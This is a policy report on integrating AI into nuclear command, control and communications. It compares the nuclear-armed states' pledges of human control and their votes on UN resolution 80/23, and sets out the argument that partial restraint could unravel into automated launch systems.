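# Military AI in nuclear operations: can restraint last when only some states keep to it?

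## What nuclear command involves and what counts as defection

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside it. Armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) across much of their work. Seven of the nine states have said, in varying terms, that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

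No treaty defines that promise. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a survey of national statements by a US research and advocacy group, found no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. One state could therefore automate much of its nuclear work while another held back. Whether the second state would continue to do so depends partly on what it thinks it is giving up, which depends on what nuclear command does and how little time it allows.

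### One alert, from satellite to launch crew

Most of what outsiders know about nuclear command concerns the United States. *Defense Primer* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites an estimate that the US network consists of about 250 separate systems. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Other states organize nuclear command differently and disclose less about it.

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the former launch officer Bruce Blair (2019) drew up a timeline for a hypothetical Russian missile attack on the United States. Within a minute of launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to warning teams at several command centres, including Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles are coming. Medium confidence is enough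 to bring in the president, whom officials reach between minutes four and nine. The head of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly how many civilians each response would kill.

Ground radars pick up the missiles only between minutes ten and fifteen. The delay matters because US warning relies on two independent kinds of sensor, based on different physical principles, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that a president under pressure may decide before the radars have provided any data.

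The president has to decide by about minute 17 for the land-based missiles to launch before Russian warheads start landing at minute 27. He normally chooses from a book of strike plans written by planners and reviewed by lawyers long before. Strategic Command can build a small new option during a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives. The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon's command centre turns his decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Launch crews check that message against codes in their own safes. Land-based missiles can fire two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, according to Knight-Boyle, and nobody can recall a missile of either type after launch.

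AI could enter this sequence at five points.

The first is warning, where software could search satellite and radar data for unusual activity faster than people can. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write that this could gain time, but that the software could also report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one.

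Threat assessment comes next, the judgement that the teams must give by minute four. A model could produce that confidence rating itself. The trouble, as Su and colleagues note, is that history offers very few nuclear crises on which to train it. There is also a structural worry. If one model combined the satellite and radar feeds, the two sensors would still be independent but the conclusion would hang on a single piece of software. Whether AI becomes a single point of failure is one of three factors on which the danger depends in CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a think-tank study of the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. (The other two are the role of humans and whether AI favours attack or defence.)

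Drafting options is an obvious candidate for AI, since Strategic Command has spent decades trying to produce new plans faster. In communications, AI could route messages around damaged links or help check that an order is genuine. The last function is launch authority, where a machine would itself give the order. The Soviet Perimeter system, meant to get a retaliatory order out even after an attack had killed the leadership, was a partial step toward this. Su and colleagues write that experts believe no autonomous nuclear weapon system operates today.

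These five points leave out a good deal. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. He was more concerned about the intelligence tools, conventional sensors and planning software around the nuclear system. Their outputs still reach nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that AI helped produce them.

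### How many minutes

Missiles from Russian territory take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near its coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). After subtracting the time for detection, briefing and transmission, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, estimates two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because analysts set aside different amounts of the half hour for confirming that the attack is real.

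Nuclear-armed neighbours have less time to assess an incoming missile than states farther apart. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use AI to respond faster.

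All these figures apply to the choice to fire before the enemy's warheads land. A president can also wait, since submarines at sea might well survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. Shanahan notes that leaders may have days or weeks in a war that grows slowly out of a regional conflict. The shortage of time therefore comes partly from geography and partly from policy, and a state that gave up the option of firing on warning would have much less reason to want a faster machine.

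### Who is in the loop

The terms for human control come largely from debates about conventional weapons. A human is *in* the loop when a person must select the target and authorise the attack. A human is *on* the loop when the system can act by itself and a person can only step in to stop it. Under full automation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons also calls "human out of the loop", no person takes part once the system is running.

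The two arrangements differ in practice when the person does nothing. If the president freezes or cannot be reached, a system with a human in the loop does not launch, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the launch.

US policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons in general, although officials sometimes say it does (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The governing directive allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The nuclear pledge is a separate and stricter standard.

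In May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, Washington again promised to keep a human in the loop both for informing the president's decision and for executing it. That promise goes beyond launch authority, the power to order nuclear use, and covers at least some decision support, meaning software that filters warnings, assesses threats or drafts options for the humans who decide. But a person can be present at each of those steps and do little more than pass the software's output along. A president who has four minutes, one confidence rating from a model and one recommended option still holds full launch authority, but may be deciding very little. Su and colleagues describe the risk of automation bias, in which people come to accept machine outputs uncritically and mistake them for their own judgement. Shanahan expects it to be worst under the stress and time pressure of a crisis.

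It also matters which human is in the loop. Many people handle a launch order, but few of them can judge it. Crews in underground bunkers get no explanation with the message, so they cannot tell whether the order is lawful or whether it responds to a real attack or a false alarm. Refusal by some crews might not stop a launch either, because five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles and only two crews need to turn their keys. Knight-Boyle concludes that the check on an unlawful order rests with the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. A state could keep every crew in place and still lose most of its human judgement if those few officers came to depend on the same software as the president.

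### Regimes and defection

In the study of international politics, a *regime* is a set of shared rules and expectations that states follow on one subject. It may rest on a treaty, public statements or habit alone. The rough agreement that humans should decide on nuclear use is a regime in this loose sense. In a *divided regime*, which some writers call two-tier, only some states keep to the restraint.

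*Defection* means doing what the restraint rules out, whether or not the state ever promised to observe it. The word suggests bad faith, which is sometimes unfair. The Arms Control Association lists statements from seven states, but Israel and North Korea are not among them. If France gave a machine the authority to launch, it would break its own promise, while North Korea would break none of its own by doing the same. This report counts both cases as defection because South Korea or Germany might face much the same danger either way.

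The political consequences would differ, though. Other governments could hold France to its own words and would have reason to doubt its other commitments, whereas they could complain about North Korea only because of the danger. North Korea's defection would probably upset fewer expectations, since nobody had planned on its restraint. A state that leaves a treaty under its exit clause falls somewhere between the two, because it has kept its word but other states have still lost its restraint.

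Open defection may be rarer than *limit-testing*, in which a state moves towards a forbidden act in steps, none of which is clearly a breach. A state might first let software filter its satellite data, then set the confidence rating, then rank the strike options, and finally show the leader a single recommendation beside a countdown. At every stage, a person would still authorise the launch. Su and colleagues observe that states have yet to specify which actions must be left to humans, so rivals watching this sequence would have no agreed point at which to object.

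### Why nobody enforces arms control

No authority above states can compel them in the way that courts and police can compel a person who breaks the law. A treaty binds only the governments that accept it, and acceptance can be slow. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) explains that in the United States, the executive branch negotiates an arms control treaty and the Senate considers whether to consent to its ratification. Many such treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and these are the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

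A state harmed by a breach must therefore respond alone or with other states that support it. It can protest, impose sanctions, withhold cooperation on other issues or stop complying itself. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides for the last of these. If one party materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other has grounds to suspend or end it.

The pledges on human control are political statements, so they lack even that much legal structure. China and the United States jointly affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) called it unclear whether either country had taken any step in line with that statement. The United States has also proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers notify one another of missile launches and set up crisis communications, but the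 five had not agreed on either by May 2026.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Nearly every agreement between nuclear powers also lacks a means of forcing them to comply.

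A country that enforces restraint through self-help, by answering a rival's automated launch system with its own, punishes defection by defecting. Outside observers may find it hard to tell whether the country is enforcing restraint or whether restraint has collapsed. By contrast, a country that answers an unfair tariff with its own can lower it again once the dispute is over.

### A regime can last and still be dangerous

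*Regime stability* is the tendency of restrained states to stay restrained even when others defect. *Crisis stability* is the absence of pressure to use nuclear weapons first in a confrontation. Su and colleagues treat strategic stability as the combination of crisis stability and arms race stability, which is the absence of an incentive to build up nuclear forces. Regime stability is separate from both and can coexist with considerable danger.

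Under launch on warning, the posture described above, a state prepares to fire its missiles after sensors report an attack and before the warheads arrive. No pledge of human control forbids this posture, and it has existed alongside the growing agreement on human control. Su and colleagues find that states have not abandoned such postures and appear to hold to them more firmly. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states kept humans in charge of launch for the next thirty years, a complete success for the regime, the human in charge in some of them would still have only minutes to judge a warning that might be false. The former Pentagon official Greg Weaver told Knight-Boyle that warning can inspire very high confidence but almost never absolute certainty.

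The Congressional Research Service presents critics' concerns about prompt launch alongside the view of some analysts who see no inherent danger in it. These analysts argue that a president can always wait, and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. Their argument is persuasive in calm times but weaker during a war between nuclear powers, when an attack is no longer implausible and waiting looks riskier.

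Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, distinguishes accidental escalation, caused by a malfunction or other unplanned event, from inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts on purpose and the other reads more hostility into the act than was intended. Escalation can also be deliberate. A ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons guards mainly against accidental escalation. It does little to prevent escalation when a leader misreads an exercise or a conventional strike, whether or not software misreads it too.

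A state could also conceivably weaken the regime while lowering the risk of a mistaken launch, if AI made warning more reliable and the state relied on it more than others thought proper. Zatsepina reviews several scholars who argue that AI could make deterrence more stable in similar ways, but doubts this because their scenarios require transparent algorithms, common protocols and mutual trust.

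## What the nuclear-armed states have promised and how they voted

A government can promise human control over the work that informs a leader's decision, the decision itself, or the execution of the order. Some governments have promised human involvement before and after the decision, others only in the decision itself, and two have made no known public promise. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for a December 2025 United Nations General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command, although the text cites promises by four of them.

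### Nine states, seven statements

The broadest wording dates from August 2022, when the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a periodic meeting of the treaty's members. According to the Arms Control Association, the three promised "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Informing a decision would include rating the warning and drafting the options, and executing it would include sending the order. The scope of the promise depends on which actions count as "critical", and each government judges that for itself. Governments could disagree, for example, about whether software that discards most satellite alerts before an analyst sees them is critical or routine.

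The United States has restated the promise repeatedly, changing it each time. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the same critical actions, both in starting and in ending nuclear use. No other government's statement mentions ending nuclear use.

Congress then wrote a narrower version into law. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI must not compromise the principle that the president's nuclear decisions require "positive human actions" to carry out. That principle protects the role of the commanders and crews who carry out an order, but not that of the people who advise the president. Software could write the president's entire briefing without violating it, as long as humans sent and carried out the order.

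The Trump administration's May 2026 report promised a human in the loop "in all cases". This promise covered advice again but dropped the reference to all critical actions. The older wording called for people at every critical step, whereas one person somewhere in the briefing chain might satisfy the newer wording. The Arms Control Association reads the 2026 sentence as reaffirming existing policy, and the administration may have intended no change.

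Britain also made a promise of its own in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. It committed to keeping "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The government thus openly allowed for AI in those systems. The word "political" refers to authority at the top, so we can infer little from it about the operators and analysts further down. France has added almost nothing to the joint text and only referred back to it in its report to the 2026 review conference.

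In 2024 Paul Dean, a US arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the allied pledge, according to the trade-press article *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won’t Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. He called the pledge "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior". Both countries have since made statements, but neither adopted the allied wording.

China made its commitment in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the leader's choice. In a white paper of November 2025, China used more general language, stating that humans should take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That sentence does not mention nuclear weapons. Requiring human responsibility is also weaker than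 requiring a human decision, since a commander can be responsible for something a machine did without his approval.

Russia told the 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This statement covers nuclear weapons in general, and Russia named no particular step at which a person must act. Russia described its present practice but did not expressly promise to continue it. The English text is an unofficial machine translation, so fine distinctions in its wording carry less weight. Russia opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements.

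India has worded its promise in two ways. In November 2025 it told the UN that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" (India 2025). In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The later wording covers more decisions, perhaps including whether to raise the alert level or move warheads. But it is looser about the human role, because a person can control a process without making each decision in it.

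Pakistan's position is harder to classify. In a submission to the UN, it noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, supported the principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. This was more an endorsement of other states' promise than a statement about Pakistan's own forces. Pakistan also warned that combining AI with nuclear force posture and employment policies could lead to miscalculation and accidents. Yet it endorsed the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the allied wording about informing and executing decisions almost word for word. On paper, this gives Pakistan a wider commitment than China or India.

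Israel and North Korea have made no known public statement on the subject. Both could have made one in the autumn of 2025, when governments explained their votes on nuclear resolutions at the UN. Israel spoke about a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, the test-ban treaty and other texts, but did not mention AI. North Korea explained its votes on two other nuclear resolutions. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in charge of them, but North Korea publicizes its arsenal and does not face that difficulty.

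### What the Assembly demanded

Mexico began consultations on the resolution in July 2025 and presented it that October to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Mexico's delegate stressed that the text had no budgetary implications and proposed no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on December 1 as resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding.

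The UN General Assembly's main demand in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states that had not already done so to publish policies affirming this and stating that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also said governments should explain how they put this into practice, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. The Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

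It is unclear which states the request to publish a policy covers. It is addressed to "nuclear-weapon states", which in the Non-Proliferation Treaty means the five recognised powers. India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state anyway, but Israel could read the request as not applying to it. The demand for human control is not limited to nuclear-weapon states.

In its preamble, the Assembly took note of the joint statement by China and the United States and of the broader commitment by France and the United Kingdom. The United States had signed the same 2022 paper as France and the United Kingdom, but the Assembly did not credit it with the broader commitment. More importantly, the Assembly demanded control over the systems themselves, which none of the four had promised in those words. China and the United States had spoken of control over a decision, and France and the United Kingdom of control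 over critical actions. Read literally, the Assembly's demand would apply to every warning sensor and data link in the network.

### No votes in favour

The Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

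The three Western powers' vote looks odd. They opposed a text demanding human control, but France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, repeated their own commitment to it. The only reason it gave for their opposition was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI.

This complaint is partly justified. The opportunities the Assembly mentioned concerned verification, transparency and accountability for disarmament. It did not mention faster or more accurate warning of an attack, a benefit a nuclear command would care about. But other governments shared the concern and did not vote no. Australia wanted more balance but supported the resolution. Switzerland also supported it, though it thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).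 Japan, a US ally, cited the need to balance risks and opportunities and abstained. The lack of a paragraph about benefits might explain why the United States, Britain and France did not support the resolution, but it does not fully explain why they voted against it rather than abstaining.

France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States requested votes on the resolution as a whole or on individual paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a tally by a disarmament group, lists separate votes on two paragraphs. One described technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunction and hallucination, and passed the Assembly by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions. The other kept the subject on the agenda for 2026 and passed by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The tally lists no separate vote on the demand for human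 control. A government that objected only to the rest of the resolution could have requested one and voted yes.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid new expectations about their conduct, which even a non-binding resolution can create. The request for a vote on the agenda paragraph fits that reading, since a standing agenda item gives other governments a regular chance to ask questions.

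The United States probably had a further motive that France and Britain did not share. On the same day, the Assembly passed a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5. The United States opposed it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while France and Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. Washington had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation now objected that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This objection was to UN involvement in AI generally, and it does not appear in the joint statement on nuclear command.

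Russia was more direct than the Western three and rejected the forum as well as the text. Its delegate told the First Committee that separating AI in nuclear command from wider questions of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the matter primarily among themselves. He also called the initiative premature, because governments had not agreed on what AI or human control means, and urged others to vote no.

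The three abstainers had different reasons. India acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises questions", but argued that the subject needed more deliberation, that AI could improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Two of these arguments resemble objections from Washington and Moscow, yet India abstained rather than voting against the text. In a separate explanation, India (2025) confirmed that it had voted for the broader resolution on military AI, with reservations about references to human rights law.

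South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* explains India's abstention differently. The commentary says India feared a norm that would impose unequal obligations and not adequately account for nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is plausible because India has often argued this way about other disarmament texts, but India's delegate did not give this reason for the vote.

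According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the resolution left out dangers from AI beyond command systems, and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. Pakistan wanted the text to say more about risk, which was partly at odds with the Western three's wish for more about benefits, and Mexico could not easily have satisfied both.

RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, but this does not explain why China abstained when the other four recognised nuclear powers voted no. Voting against a resolution that cited Xi's own affirmation would have been awkward, but the United States still voted against it. China may have been more uneasy about the request to publish national policies. Its delegate objected to uniform standards of transparency when speaking about another nuclear resolution in the same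 committee, and insisted that such measures be voluntary and suited to national conditions. Mexico's text had made the reporting voluntary, which may have been enough to keep China from voting no.

Mexico had softened the text during negotiations, hoping for broader support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the final version was much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

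### New York in October, Shenzhen in November

Russia's preferred forum is the P5 process, in which officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have met from time to time since 2010 to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another. They met again in New York in the week of October 5, 2026, during the First Committee's session. The talks were unpublicised, and diplomats confirmed them only anonymously, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

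None of the five governments has publicly said what the officials discussed or whether they agreed on anything. In April, France, which chairs the process, had announced that the year's agenda would cover measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the test-ban treaty, and talks on strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks or stability, but the French foreign minister did not mention it. The atmosphere was also poor, since a US official used a public event that week to repeat accusations of secret nuclear testing by China and Russia.

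Six weeks later the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. The full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear war. It does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons.

The omission is striking because the three leaders would have given up almost nothing by agreeing to such a sentence. Xi had affirmed human control with the previous US president two years earlier, and both Russia and the United States had told the 2026 review conference that they maintained it. It would have been the first time all three leaders made the promise together. Perhaps nobody proposed it, or the three could not agree on wording. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still cover AI, and China's foreign minister said that working-level coordination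 would continue. The Korea Times reported Trump as saying that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good.

### Whether there are two tiers

Grouping the nine states by their promises gives a different result from grouping them by their votes. The three governments with the most detailed promises voted the same way as the two that have made none, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Ranking the states by restraint would put China ahead of Britain if the ranking were based on the vote, and would probably do the reverse if it were based on the promises.

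Neither list is evidence of what a state does with its forces. As far as experts can tell, no state operates an autonomous nuclear weapon system, so all nine appear to be in the same tier on launch authority. They may differ a good deal in their use of AI for warning, threat assessment and drafting options, but the published statements do not show how.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, lists uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states among the resolution's limits. The vote shows the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states more clearly, though 41 states without nuclear weapons also abstained. The nuclear-armed states have made promises of varying strength, and none has been shown to have abandoned restraint. A two-tier regime is therefore possible but does not yet exist. It would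 emerge if one of the nine gave a machine the authority to launch, or moved so close to doing so that its rivals stopped believing a human was deciding.

| State | Public promise on human control | Vote on resolution 80/23 | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Against | How many people take part, at which steps, and how far they may rely on software |
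| United Kingdom | Human control and involvement in all critical actions; "human political control" at all times (2022) | Against | Which actions are critical |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022) | Against | Which actions are critical |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" (2026) | Against | Which steps need a person, and whether the practice will continue |
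| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained | Warning, assessment, drafting of options and execution |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "under human control" (2026) | Abstained | Whether a person makes each decision or supervises; the role of AI in warning |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over nuclear use; endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint for Action | Abstained | How the principle applies to its own forces |
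| Israel | None known | Against | The entire question |
| North Korea | None known | Against | The entire question |

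## The case that partial restraint unravels

If one of the nine nuclear-armed states let a machine order a nuclear launch, the other eight would have to decide whether to keep holding back. A pessimist expects most of them to follow, because each defection would make the remaining states feel less safe and leave fewer governments in a position to object to the next one. Only the first defector needs to want an automated arsenal for its own sake, since the others might build such systems even if they would much prefer a world without them.

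### Precautions that look like threats

The argument starts from the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with safety at home, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, and whether Britain intended to do so made little difference to Germany.

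AI in nuclear command could create the same problem. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study sponsored by the US State Department, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) write that China's military has long worried about a stealth attack its sensors would miss. They think this worry makes China particularly likely to add AI to early warning. Beijing would see that as a precaution, but Washington would have to plan for a rival that could fire sooner after an alarm, including a false one.

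Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with nuclear command software, because a program that matches an incoming attack to a retaliation plan could also help to coordinate a first strike, and foreign intelligence services would struggle to tell which use its owner intended.

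Jervis illustrated the difficulty of cooperation with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but any of them may leave if he suspects that another is about to. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, since the others then expect him to leave. In the same way, all nine nuclear-armed governments could prefer that no machine be able to launch nuclear weapons, yet each could build one because it suspects that others will.

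Partial restraint unravels mainly because states fear being exploited. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rivals do, but a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Americans disagreed about how vulnerable they were when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe.

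Large nuclear arsenals are hard to destroy, but the leaders and communications that control them are much easier targets. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that one reason a government might automate is fear of decapitation, an attack that kills the leadership before it can order retaliation. A government with that fear would be uneasy waiting for proof of what its rival has built.

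Jervis also found the reasoning of an arms race in a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army reasoned that if Russia built a line there and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up in the same position as before. The army therefore favoured building. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither country would build, which Jervis thought strongly biased the analysis. A defence ministry could write much the same paper about automated command today and leave out the possibility that neither side would automate.

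Officials make matters worse when they assume their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". A government that thinks this way will treat a rival's protest against its new warning software as a sign of aggressive plans, and will feel vindicated when the rival builds its own. Governments can also trust a rival too much. Jervis wrote that Britain, anxious to avoid a needless conflict, took Hitler for a leader with limited grievances. So governments cannot escape the dilemma just by assuming the best of one another.

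### Falling behind, and being too slow

A state may also care about *relative gains*, meaning how much it benefits compared with its rivals. Suppose AI gave Russia five more minutes of warning and the United States two. Both countries would have more time to catch a false alarm, but some planners in Washington would still see a loss, because the Russian advantage might be useful in a war. Jervis noted the same worry about cooperation in general, writing that letting another state gain makes it more likely to cooperate, provided the gain does not leave it better able to threaten you later. A planner who thinks this way would see holding back while a rival advances as falling behind, even if nothing at home has changed.

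Parity is harder to maintain among three nuclear powers than between two. CNAS describes a shift from a nuclear order led by the United States and Russia to a more volatile one that includes China. Anything the United States does to keep up with Russia also affects its position against China, which may then respond to a move that was not aimed at it.

Rivals have also lost some of their means of reassuring each other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. They add that inspectors under an earlier treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off, and that no equivalent physical test exists for AI. Jervis thought inspection could meet a significant part of a state's need to guard against future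 threats. Without inspection, a cautious planner will probably overestimate the rival's progress.

In a crisis, each state also fears being slower than the other. Econlib's biography *Thomas Schelling* quotes the economist's comparison of the Cold War to a duel. If both duellists were sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by shooting first, and each would have little reason to fear that the other would. A duellist who doubts he could return fire must either shoot early on weak evidence or become faster. Automation appeals to a state in that position as a way to become faster without striking first.

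Pressure to abandon restraint could also come from conventional war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that AI could speed up conventional war so much that a government might fear a rapid defeat and automate its nuclear command in case its leaders were killed. The first state to abandon nuclear restraint could then be responding to drones and targeting software, which no nuclear pledge covers.

Some evidence of these fears comes from an exercise in which Wehsener and colleagues asked US officials and AI researchers to act as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The players quickly began to worry about the other side's AI, particularly that a rival might skip reliability testing to deploy sooner. Some wanted to keep AI systems they did not trust running during the crisis to find out how accurate the systems were. Wehsener and colleagues concluded that their interviews,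 discussions and exercise supported existing worries about a "race to the bottom". They also reported signs of hedging in Russia and China, and an apparent fear in Moscow that whoever moved first would gain an overwhelming advantage.

The players' behaviour only partly fits the pessimistic account. They trusted human advisers more than AI ones, and some proposed moving money out of AI research and into conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. A state that felt threatened by a rival's AI might therefore respond by building more missiles, which would be an arms race but would not break the promise of human control. The players also came from American government and industry, so the exercise is weak evidence of how officials in Moscow or Beijing would react.

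### The call for an American dead hand

Two American specialists in nuclear deterrence have proposed the kind of step that the pessimist predicts. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving US leaders too little time to respond. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, and hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Lowther and McGiffin quoted an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, who estimated that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch.

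They proposed that the president decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. They stressed that this went further than the Soviet Perimeter system, because the American system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the attack.

They also discussed three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles near Russia and China to leave them equally little time to respond, hoping to push them into arms control. But if a single nuclear power such as China refused to take part, they wrote, arms control "becomes untenable and a race for first-strike dominance ensues".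 This is the unravelling argument, applied to missiles rather than AI. They ended by saying that choosing among these options was not their primary concern, so the 2019 article was more a warning about lost response time than a firm demand for automation.

Lowther and McGiffin took a firmer position five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). They pointed out that China and North Korea had been expanding their arsenals and that Russia had suspended its participation in New START, while the United States had added no weapons. They argued that the US arsenal had fallen further behind those of its rivals and that this made an automated system necessary.

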